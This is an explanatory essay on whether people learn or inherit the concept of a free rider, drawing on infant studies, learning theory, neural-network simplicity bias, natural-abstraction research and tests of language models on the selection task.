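
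Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the infants may have chosen the helper simply because they enjoyed watching the climber bounce up and down when it reached the top. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants chose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in this version had not pointed steadily up the hill, so infants might not have understood what it was trying to do. Both explanations fit the choices in the original study, and small experiments were unlikely to decide between them.

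ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that runs large joint replications, took up the question in its fourth project, which Hamlin helped lead. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents registered the method and analysis in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and got usable data from 567. Some infants saw a climber being helped and hindered, while others saw the same pushes applied to an inanimate object.

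In the social condition, 49.34 percent chose the helper, and in the condition with the inanimate object, 55.85 percent chose the shape that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. In the 2007 study, 93 percent had chosen the helper. The report concludes that the preference in this set-up is either absent, or weaker or slower to develop than earlier work had suggested.

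Hamlin helped to run the replication, so its failure is hard to blame on sceptics misunderstanding the method. But the analysis left out almost half of the infants, and a procedure that has to work in 37 laboratories may not hold infants' attention as well as one that a single team has refined for years. Another ManyBabies project, on whether infants learn simple patterns in strings of syllables, also found no effect. Perhaps several of the original findings were wrong, or perhaps infants are difficult to test in this way, in which case the original successes are harder to interpret too.

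Nativists have since studied even younger infants. In 2025, Alessandra Geraci, Luca Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported that newborns about five days old looked more at helping than at hindering. In an interview on *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin discusses how this fits with the failed replication and describes recent trouble reproducing classic findings in the laboratory but not online. If the newborn result holds up, it would be strong evidence for some innate social preference, because five-day-olds have had very little time to learn about helpfulness. It would be weaker evidence about what newborns understand, because an infant can find an event interesting without approving of anyone in it.

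### Core knowledge of people and their relationships

Less ambitious nativists claim that infants start with a few broad systems for understanding the world and learn the rest. Cain describes two versions of this "core knowledge" approach, by the developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke. Carey proposes three systems, for objects, agents and number. Spelke proposes six, and divides social understanding between two of them. The agent system represents people and animals as acting on things for a purpose, while the social being system represents them as sharing experiences and forming bonds.

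This division suggests a different reading of the hill experiments. Spelke points out that a helper also copies the climber, since both move up the hill, whereas a hinderer moves the opposite way. An infant could therefore prefer the helper because it seems more sociable, without understanding that it was helping the climber reach its goal. That understanding would require combining information from both systems, which Spelke thinks young infants cannot do. Children manage it later, with the help of language.

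To see someone as a free rider, a child has to understand what that person was trying to do and how their choice affected people who were relying on them. On Spelke's account, the innate systems provide the components of that concept, but the child has to combine them. Her view is therefore strongly nativist about agents and social bonds, but compatible with the concept of a free rider being learned.

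Other researchers think more social concepts are innate. Ashley Thomas has proposed that infants also represent relationships, such as how close two people are. In a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, infants and toddlers saw a puppet share food with one woman in a way that involved saliva, and play ball with another. When the puppet later showed distress, the children tended to look first at the woman who had shared its food, as if they expected her to respond. Such an expectation could help children learn who has failed to help. But even the younger infants were eight months old and had often seen who shared food with whom, so they may have learned the expectation.

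The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that theories combining innate and learned concepts are needlessly complicated. If children can learn many concepts, it is simpler to suppose that they learn all of them. Cain replies that the empiricist's theory may not be simpler once we consider biology. Spiders don't learn to spin webs, and the human body consists largely of specialised organs, so a mind with no specialised parts would itself need explaining.

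### Learning how far a rule extends

Empiricists have to show that ordinary experience contains enough information for people to learn the distinctions they make. Shaun Nichols and colleagues tried to do this for moral rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). Many rules forbid people to cause something but do not require them to prevent it. A child might learn not to drop litter, for example, without concluding that she must pick up everyone else's. Adults rarely explain this limit, which had led some philosophers to suspect that children have an innate moral grammar.

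Nichols and colleagues proposed that children find the limit by noticing what is missing from the examples. If a rule forbade both dropping litter and leaving it on the ground, a child would expect to hear complaints about both. If every complaint is about dropping litter, the narrower rule becomes more likely. Statisticians call this the size principle. When several possible rules fit all the examples, it favours the one that covers the fewest cases:

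$$P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

Here $h$ is a possible rule, $P(h)$ is how plausible it was at the start, $|h|$ is the number of cases it covers, and $n$ is the number of examples.

The same reasoning applies to free riding. Suppose a child is considering two rules about whom people blame when a group tidies a classroom. The wide rule covers everyone who doesn't help, and the narrow one covers only those who choose not to. The wide rule covers 20 cases, and in 10 of them the person chose not to help. The child then hears four people scolded, all of whom chose not to help. Each scolding had a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one, so the four together are 2⁴ = 16 times as likely under the narrow rule. If the child originally found the rules equally plausible, the probability of the narrow rule is now 16/17, or about 94 percent,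 even though nobody has told the child that being too ill to help is an excuse.

Adults do seem to reason this way. When Nichols and colleagues showed them examples of people breaking unfamiliar rules, participants inferred narrower rules if every example involved something a person had done, and wider ones if some involved letting something happen. In transcripts of adults talking to young children, most examples of rule-breaking also involved something a person had done. These findings show that the evidence is available to young children and that adults can use it, but not that young children do.

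The calculation also depends on the scoldings being a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If teachers scold only what they happen to see, and deliberate idleness is easier to see than other failures to help, the child will be too confident in the narrow rule. More importantly, she must already have both rules in mind. The size principle explains how she decides between "didn't help" and "chose not to help", but not how she came to think about choices at all. A nativist can accept the whole calculation and say that the concept of choosing comes from an innate system for understanding agents, while an empiricist also has to explain how she learned that concept.

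### Social rules as a cultural inheritance

Nichols's learner relies on other people for examples, but Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, gives other people a much larger role. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), she argues that children acquire from their culture both particular rules and much of the mental equipment for thinking about rules.

Heyes begins with how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. In her account, two kinds of process produce this behaviour. Some are automatic, such as learning from reward and punishment. People inherit these genetically, but they are not specialised for norms and also operate in many other animals. The others are explicit, such as judging that someone has broken a rule and saying why. These are specialised for norms, but children build them from more general abilities, including reasoning and thinking about other minds,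 through conversation and conflict with others. Elsewhere, Heyes compares specialised skills like these to literacy, which children also learn from the people around them.

Her account offers an answer to the findings about free riders, because a specialised skill acquired in childhood would let adults recognise them unprompted and by a very specific standard. It also answers Cosmides's question about how a child could know which episodes count as cheating. Adults enforce the rule in front of the child and talk about it, so the child sees which acts make people angry and hears their reasons.

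Cross-cultural evidence is harder to interpret. In 2002, Lawrence Sugiyama, John Tooby and Cosmides reported results from versions of the selection task they gave to the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar chose the cards that could expose a cheat about as often as Harvard students did, though they were more likely to turn over the other cards as well. Because the two groups grew up so differently, the similarity could mean that they didn't learn the skill from their cultures. But every culture might teach such a useful skill, since every known society has exchange and adults everywhere have reason to complain about cheats.

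A stronger test would compare children who hear different amounts of talk about rules and reasons. If Heyes is right, those who hear less should develop the explicit skills more slowly, even when they are just as able in other respects. A nativist would expect much smaller differences. Heyes also needs to explain why people care so much, because it is hard to see how genes could attach anger to a concept that each child has to learn. She can reply that being exploited is unpleasant in itself and that children learn to connect the feeling with the act, though this explains a victim's anger better than a bystander's.

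### What artificial networks can show

Some nativists have claimed that people need specialised mechanisms, not merely that they have them. Cosmides suspected that a few general-purpose mechanisms could be shown to be inadequate in principle for the problems humans solve. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that a mind has to consist largely of specialised modules, partly because a general system that searched all its information before each decision would never finish calculating.

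An artificial network can be a counterexample to the claim that learning a social concept requires a built-in module for it. Suppose a network with a general-purpose learning rule and no built-in module for free riders learns to distinguish people who are unwilling to contribute from people who are unable to, and applies the distinction correctly in new cases. This would show that a learner can acquire the concept without such a module. Language models already show something similar on the selection task, where, like people, they do better with rules that make everyday sense. But training may itself produce specialised parts inside the network, in which case Carruthers could still be right that a capable mind needs modules. The network would refute only the claim that designers or evolution must build them in beforehand.

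Networks also bear on an older objection to empiricism, which Carey has revived. She argues that nobody has managed to define most abstract concepts in sensory terms, so people can't have built them from sensory experience. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, a moderate empiricist, answered in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that image-recognition networks build such concepts without definitions. Successive layers discard differences of position, angle and lighting until very different pictures of chairs produce similar internal activity. This is a good reply for chairs, but motives are more difficult, because two people who contribute nothing may look exactly alike and differ only in what they could have done. Buckner also argues that learners need built-in general faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, which is more built-in structure than critics often assume empiricists accept.

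The fact that a network can learn social concepts doesn't show how children learn them. Nativists and empiricists disagree about the human acquisition base, the unlearned capacities that people use to acquire concepts, and a network has a different base. The two can therefore acquire the same concept in different ways. A network would support empiricism about people only if it learned the concept from something like the experience that people have.

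A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while current large language models train on trillions, including text that explains free riding outright. But children also have experience that a text-trained model lacks. They see faces, want the toy that another child won't share, and find out what happens when they don't help. Comparing only the amount of data is therefore misleading, since some of the child's may be more useful.

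Researchers can narrow the gap by training networks on what children see and hear. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues did this in 2024 with 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Using general-purpose learning and a small fraction of the child's experience, their network learned to match some words, such as "ball", to the right pictures. The words named visible things, so the study doesn't show whether the same method would work for a word like "unfair".

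A similar experiment on free riding could train two networks on the same recordings of children sharing and playing, with a built-in tendency to represent people's goals in only one of them. If the network without that tendency learned not to count people who couldn't contribute as free riders, the case that children need an innate system for understanding agents would be much weaker. If only the network with the tendency learned this, nativists would have some support, but a different general-purpose network might still learn it without the tendency built in.

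## How a network forms concepts that nobody labelled

A network with no built-in concept of free riding can still learn to represent something like it, because knowing who tends to withhold contributions helps it predict what happens next. A simplified public goods game shows how much this knowledge helps.

### Why prediction rewards a representation of disposition

Suppose a network watches thousands of players for 20 rounds each and has to say, before every round, how likely each player is to contribute. Half of the players contribute with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, whatever the others do, and nothing in the data marks which players are which. Training penalises the network according to the probability $p$ that it gave to what the player actually did:

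$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p$$

A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits if the event happens and 3.32 bits if it doesn't. Language models learn to predict the next word using the same kind of loss.

A predictor that treats all players alike can do no better than a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 20 bits per player over the 20 rounds. A predictor given each player's type would have an average loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per round. The network isn't given the types, but it can start with even odds and adjust them after each round. This adds at most 1 bit over the whole series, because the correct type starts with a probability of one half, and halving a probability adds exactly 1 bit to the loss. The average total loss is therefore at most 1 + 20 × 0.469, or about 10.4 bits.

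Most of the adjustment happens early. After a single contribution, the odds are 9 to 1 that the player is a reliable contributor, and the best forecast of the probability that they contribute in the next round rises from 0.5 to 0.82. After two contributions it is 0.89. Gradient descent changes the network in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it tends to make the network's internal activity depend on each player's record in this way, even without a label saying "free rider".

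The network doesn't need to represent explicit types, however, because a count of past contributions is enough to make the best possible forecast. The count reduces the 524,288 possible records of 19 rounds to 20 cases. A count alone is a poor concept, because it supports no inferences beyond the next round. But if the players who withhold tokens also avoid the cleaning and break their promises, a single variable for disposition improves the forecasts of all three behaviours. Training on all three would therefore favour forming a concept more than training on tokens alone.

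### One variable for two kinds of people

Now suppose that half of the low contributors are unwilling to contribute, and the other half contribute in every round but lose their tokens on the way nine times out of ten. The network's data include only the tokens that arrive. Both kinds of player deliver with probability 0.1, so distinguishing between them would save 0 bits. One latent variable, a quantity that isn't observed directly but helps to explain what is, can account for all the data.

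Such a network would forecast as well as anyone could. But unlike the participants in Delton and colleagues' experiments, it would put unlucky people in the same category as unwilling ones, even after more rounds of the same kind.

Different data might lead a network to distinguish unwilling players from unlucky ones. Suppose some players receive fines, and in the round after a fine the unwilling ones contribute with probability 0.9, while the unlucky ones still contribute with probability only 0.1. A network that lumps them together can only forecast 0.5 for those rounds, for a loss of 1 bit per prediction. Once it has seen how each player responded to earlier fines, it could reduce that loss to about 0.47 bits by keeping the two kinds apart. But if only one round in a hundred follows a fine, the saving averages about 0.005 bits per round, roughly a hundredth of what the network gained by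 separating high contributors from low ones. Training would probably separate high contributors from low ones long before it separated the unwilling from the unlucky, and a small network might never learn the second distinction.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) offers a mathematical account of how such a split could happen. In this account, each new piece of experience goes to the concept that describes it most briefly, so the boundaries between concepts move as experience accumulates. Astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and merged them when they realised that both were Venus. The concept of a low contributor would split by the same process once there were enough responses to fines that distinguishing two kinds of player made the total description shorter, even with the added length of describing both kinds.

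People constantly argue about motives and offer excuses in their writing. A forum post, *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, suggests that "betrayal" and "fairness" are like "trees" for a model trained to predict the whole internet, because they matter so often that it is hard to imagine a simpler set of concepts that would predict as much. This is plausible, but such a model has to predict what people write about betrayal, including false accusations and dishonest excuses. Its concept of betrayal could therefore match what people call betrayal more closely than actual betrayal.

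### Which rule a network prefers

Many rules can fit even rich data, and a network learns one of them. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studied which rules networks learn in a problem small enough to count all the possibilities. Each rule took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random would, on average, do no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better than chance when the correct rule was simple.

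The explanation seems to lie in the networks before training. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule each setting produced. Simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones, in line with a bound from earlier research:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

$P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters produce the rule $f$, $K(f)$ is the rule's complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. To estimate complexity, the researchers wrote out a rule's 128 answers in order and measured how far a computer could compress them. A list of all yeses compresses to almost nothing, while a list with no pattern hardly compresses. The formula sets an upper limit on $P(f)$, so it implies complicated rules are rare but not that every simple rule is common.

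This preference is called simplicity bias. Complicated rules vastly outnumber simple ones, so a learner without the bias would nearly always find a complicated rule that fitted the training half by accident. To check that the bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. These networks still fitted the training half perfectly but did much worse on the test when the correct rule was simple. When the correct rule was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

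*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the theory behind the formula shows only that a strongly biased network will favour simplicity, not why networks are biased. Rules with seven inputs are also far simpler than a concept of free riding, but a similar bias could affect how a network learns that concept. In Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased networks, the rule that training found most often was typically simpler than the correct one. "Delivered little" is a simpler rule than "could have contributed and chose not to", so a network might learn it instead. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes the bias as a preference for simple hypotheses even over more complex ones that fit equally well and may be more robust.

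How simple a concept is for a network also depends on what the network already represents. If it has learned about people's intentions from other data, it may need to add only a little to represent "chose not to". A network that has seen only tokens would first have to construct the idea of choice. The same examples of free riding could therefore produce different concepts in the two networks.

A network's architecture affects how strong its bias towards simplicity is. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews findings that the bias varies with the activation function, the formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. Transformers, which most language models use, also have a stronger bias than an older design called the LSTM. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which the bias of transformers was strong enough for researchers to construct noisy data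 sets that transformers failed to learn from. A network like that might fail to learn that players can be excused for illness, because the occasional case would look like an error in the data. Special activation functions can instead produce a bias towards complexity.

The way developers present the data also affects what a network learns. *Sometimes less is more* cites a finding that transformers with a fixed training budget can learn some algorithmic tasks better from a small set of repeated examples than from a larger set seen once. So whether a network forms the human concept of a free rider may depend partly on decisions unrelated to free riding, such as how often to repeat training examples.

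### Natural abstractions

Some researchers expect these differences between networks to matter less than they seem to, because the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any learner. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In his sense, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. He argues that these summaries are usually much smaller than the things they summarise. For example, AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that a complete description of a wheel's atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers. A driver needs only a few, such as the wheel's size and how fast it is turning. Wentworth also argues that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will converge on approximately the same ones.

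A player's disposition is a similar summary. Everything in her brain and upbringing may affect how she uses her tokens, but someone planning next month's project mostly needs to know how often she contributes.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which two learners must share a concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had pointed out that models with identical predictions can differ completely internally. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

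Let $X_1$ be a player's record in rounds 1 to 10, $X_2$ the record in rounds 11 to 20, and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. The first condition, mediation, is that the two records are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. The second, redundancy, is that either record alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

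$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0$$

The quantity $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing the first record. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. Anyone can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and it accounts for what distant portions have in common.

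In the original game, where players contribute with probability 0.9 or 0.1, disposition meets both conditions almost perfectly. The two records are independent once the type is known, and uncertainty about the type falls from 0.469 bits after one round to about 0.003 bits after ten. The table compares four variables that a learner might use when the unlucky players are included again.

| Variable | Accounts for what the two records share? | Can be read from either record alone? |
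|---|---|---|
| High or low contributor | yes | almost always |
| High contributor, unwilling or unlucky | yes | no |
| The exact record of rounds 1 to 10 | yes | no, only from the first |
| What the player did in round 1 | no | no, only from the first |

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. This holds because all the information common to both records must pass through a mediating variable, and a redundant variable consists entirely of such information. So if Alice uses "high or low contributor" and Bob's variable mediates, she can recover hers from his. For example, someone who knows that a player is unlucky also knows that she is a low contributor.

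The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could use the exact record of the first ten rounds as his latent variable, or that of the last ten, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each record. If she sorts players into high, unwilling and unlucky, it isn't. The human concept of a free rider is therefore not a natural latent of the contribution records, but "low contributor" is. Which concepts are natural depends on what the learners observe. If each record also showed how the player responded to several fines, either record would be enough to tell the unwilling from the unlucky, and the finer variable would become natural too.

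Real players fit the conditions less well. Many people cooperate only while others do, so their later contributions depend on what the group did earlier as well as on their own disposition. Others give up on the group halfway through, so their two records point to different types. A natural latent for such players would have to describe how they respond to others rather than how often they contribute, and an exact one may not exist.

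The theorem also assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide up the observations. It doesn't prove that a network will represent a natural latent when one exists. Wentworth and Lorell expect that networks often will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the observations share, and a system with limited internal capacity benefits from using the smallest one. Their expectation is reasonable, but only experiments can test it.

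### How similar separately trained networks become

Most of the experiments compare networks that learned from different data. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few early studies of image models found that the more powerful ones had more similar representations. A 2021 paper named this the Anna Karenina scenario, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended the idea in their Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures or text.

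"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their accompanying text. For each picture, it found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. For the accompanying text, it found the ten other texts that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, although neither model had been trained on the other's kind of data.

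Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this sort of comparison can make larger networks look more alike purely by chance. Networks that describe each item with more numbers score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their texts, and counted only the similarity above the level measured after shuffling.

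After this correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between lists of neighbours remained, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

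Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the lists of neighbours show much. With only 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model may both match one car to another because there is nothing closer. Given millions of items, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model a description of the same make. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the average overlap between the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept agreeing under the same test, so the test being harder cannot explain the whole drop. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text seem to form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

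Other work finds more detailed agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements, even when several captions fit one picture. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network using the shortest possible connections, and found that the networks of more capable models joined more of the same pairs. The agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match. They therefore dispute Gröger and colleagues' emphasis on neighbours but confirm that relationships converge more than distances do.

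For social concepts, it matters most that networks agree on distinctions within a category. A man who ate his group's food and a man who lost it both came back with nothing. Two networks could agree completely on who came back with nothing and still disagree about which man was free riding. None of these studies tested such a case, so their results are better evidence that networks share broad social categories than that they share the human concept of a free rider.

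It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models using a measure that can detect the direction of convergence, and found that other kinds of model converge towards language models more than language models converge towards them. The forum essay *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories. People chose what to record in both pictures and text, so the networks could agree with one another because they all learned from human records.

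### Whether niceness is natural

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that learners often converge on similar concepts but questions whether this shows which concepts are natural. It compares this to evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both need to swim fast. But their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which don't have one, look very different. Similarly, networks trained in similar ways may form similar concepts even if not every mind would form them.

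The post's main example is image recognition. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about normal photographs, but a barely visible change to a picture can make them label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers on several versions of an image at different resolutions, the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For example, when a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would label it a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. The human-like concept could be learned from the same photographs, but the networks formed it only when they were also trained to be consistent across resolutions.

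Some readers objected that the post did not clearly separate natural concepts from convergent ones. One replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. If those pressures were enough to produce a concept, the two hypotheses would differ little, but the classifiers suggest that they are not always enough. Another reader proposed a useful test: train one learner on another's judgements and see whether both generalise in the same way. For free riding, a second network could be trained on the first one's classifications of ordinary games, and both could then be tested on players who had lost their tokens.

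The dispute is sharper over niceness, because many people hope AI systems will turn out to be nice. Wentworth claims that people value things, such as trees or other people, for which there are natural abstractions, not that human values as a whole are a natural abstraction. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than "human values", but he isn't confident, and he accepts that they may be natural only in a world consisting mainly of human minds. AISafety.info similarly treats niceness and property rights as possible natural abstractions, but not a specific moral outlook such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics.

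Nate Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on details of our history that an AI is unlikely to share. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making it easier to form alliances. But a reputation for honesty could have served the same purpose, and so could having a mind that others could easily read. Even among creatures that came to care about their partners, many details could vary, such as how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares also suspects that people feel empathy partly because they use the same mental machinery to understand others as they use to understand themselves, and an AI might have no such overlap. An AI that examined its own motives might also decide that its niceness was only a means to an end and replace it with something more efficient.

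One reply is that evolution has produced friendly behaviour in many animals, so it is not peculiar to humans. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* offers an explanation for this, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Relatives tend to live near one another, so individuals who cooperate often meet others who do, and they meet the same partners repeatedly. But the commenter doubts that this would help with a powerful AI, which will not have evolved alongside us and has little reason to expect its choices to match ours.

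Much of the disagreement comes from treating the concept of niceness and the motive to be nice as the same thing. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that people have the concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism, though they are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists. Most of Soares's arguments are about the motive. A system that has to predict people needs an accurate concept of human niceness, however peculiar its details, even if the system is not nice itself. Soares's point about those details also applies to the concept, but mainly for systems that never learn from humans, such as a network trained only on games between artificial agents.

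The concept of a free rider probably combines distinctions that any social species would find useful with judgments particular to humans. Any group of agents with shared projects will do better if its members can tell who contributes. Anyone who can fine or persuade the others also has a reason to separate the unwilling from the unable, because only the unwilling will respond. This distinction should be useful well beyond our species. There is less reason to expect an alien learner to condemn people who opt out before they have taken anything, as humans tend to, or to agree with us about how large a sacrifice a group can fairly demand.

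## Evidence that trained models have social concepts

It is hard to tell whether existing models can distinguish people who won't contribute from people who can't, because a language model can repeat what people have written about free riders without being able to recognise one. To address this, researchers test models on puzzles with new rules and on stories in which a small change should reverse the answer, or they examine the network's internal activity. They also study agents that learn only by playing games and so have no text to copy.

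### Language models on the selection task

Most people fail the four-card selection task when the rule is abstract but do much better when it concerns under-age drinking or another kind of cheating. Cosmides took this as evidence of an evolved mechanism for social exchange. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) looks for a similar pattern in five language models, none of which had such a mechanism built in.

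The rules were newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. One realistic rule was that passengers leaving the US must have shown a passport, and one arbitrary rule was that cards with a plural word must also have a positive emotion. The models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time.

All five models did better on the realistic rules. The difference was statistically significant for three of them and fell just short for the other two. The 985 people tested online did badly. In the first group of participants, the success rates estimated from a fitted statistical model were about 6 percent on a typical arbitrary rule and 15 percent on a realistic one, both below guessing. Only the slowest 15 percent of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on the realistic rules. Both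 the models and the people did better on realistic rules, but the models solved more of the problems than most people did.

This result rules out the idea that only a built-in mechanism for social exchange could make realistic rules easier to reason about, but it doesn't show why the models found them easier. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text. Alternatively, because most text describes believable situations, a network that predicts text well may become better at reasoning about those situations.

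The result is also weak evidence for a concept of cheating. One realistic rule, that children must finish their homework before playing games, is close to a social exchange. Others, such as that flowers must have fertiliser or that clothes for the thrift store must be old, are not, and the main results don't separate the two kinds. When the researchers shuffled the halves of the realistic rules, producing nonsense such as that international passengers must have a medical degree, the models still did well above chance. Their performance fell close to chance when a rule contradicted what people expect, for example by requiring those passengers to show a driving licence instead of a passport. Familiar material seems to have helped the models even when the rule made no sense as a way to catch cheaters.

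*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 problems. Half of the rules stated what someone must or must not do, such as "a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled". The other half described arbitrary pairings of numbers and letters. To solve a problem, a model had to select both correct cards and no others. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved without first seeing any examples.

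| Model | Rules about what someone must do | Arbitrary descriptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |

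Every model did better on the rules about what someone must do than on the descriptions. But those rules also made everyday sense, while the descriptions were deliberately arbitrary, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. The word "must" is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the arbitrary rules in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment also contained it. And the rule about gloves concerns a hazard, so a model could get it right without any concept of cheating.

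Abe and colleagues also found that some correct answers came from a shortcut. People often choose the cards a rule mentions and ignore any "not" in it, a habit psychologists call matching bias. When the second half of a rule about conduct contained no negation, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could break the rule in 40 to 55 percent of cases. With a "not" added, that card was also the one the rule mentioned, and the model chose it in 90 to 95 percent of cases. The three strongest models chose the right card every time in both versions, so the shortcut can't explain their success.

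Older models benefited less from social content. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that social rules helped, but less than one might expect from networks trained on human writing. More recent models sometimes solve the task almost perfectly. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) reports an August 2025 test of three models and 169 people on a passport rule. In English, GPT-4o solved it in about 85 percent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 98 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all of them, compared with 19 percent of people. In Russian, GPT-4o solved it in only 45 percent of attempts, slightly below the human rate. The study had no abstract version of the task for comparison, and the models may have seen a very similar passport rule in training, because Lampinen and colleagues had already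 published one.

As models improve at logic, the selection task becomes less useful for studying their social concepts. A model that solves every version of the task does no better on the versions about cheating, even if it has an excellent concept of cheating. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the later published version of Lampinen and colleagues' work, reports that writing out the reasoning first sometimes helped large models with unfamiliar rules, which narrowed the gap with familiar ones.

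A better test would use the reversed rules from Cosmides's experiments, which none of the experiments above included. With these rules, looking for cheats and following logic lead to different cards. A model might still choose the logical cards because the question asks for violations of the rule, so the experimenter should also ask which cards could expose someone who took a benefit without earning it. A model that answers both questions correctly can distinguish cheating from breaking the rule, which many people in Cosmides's experiments did not do.

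### Beliefs and intentions

To recognise free riders, a model has to keep track of what people know and want, because someone who doesn't know that the group is collecting money, or who thinks he has already paid, isn't a free rider. Psychologists usually test this ability with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate.

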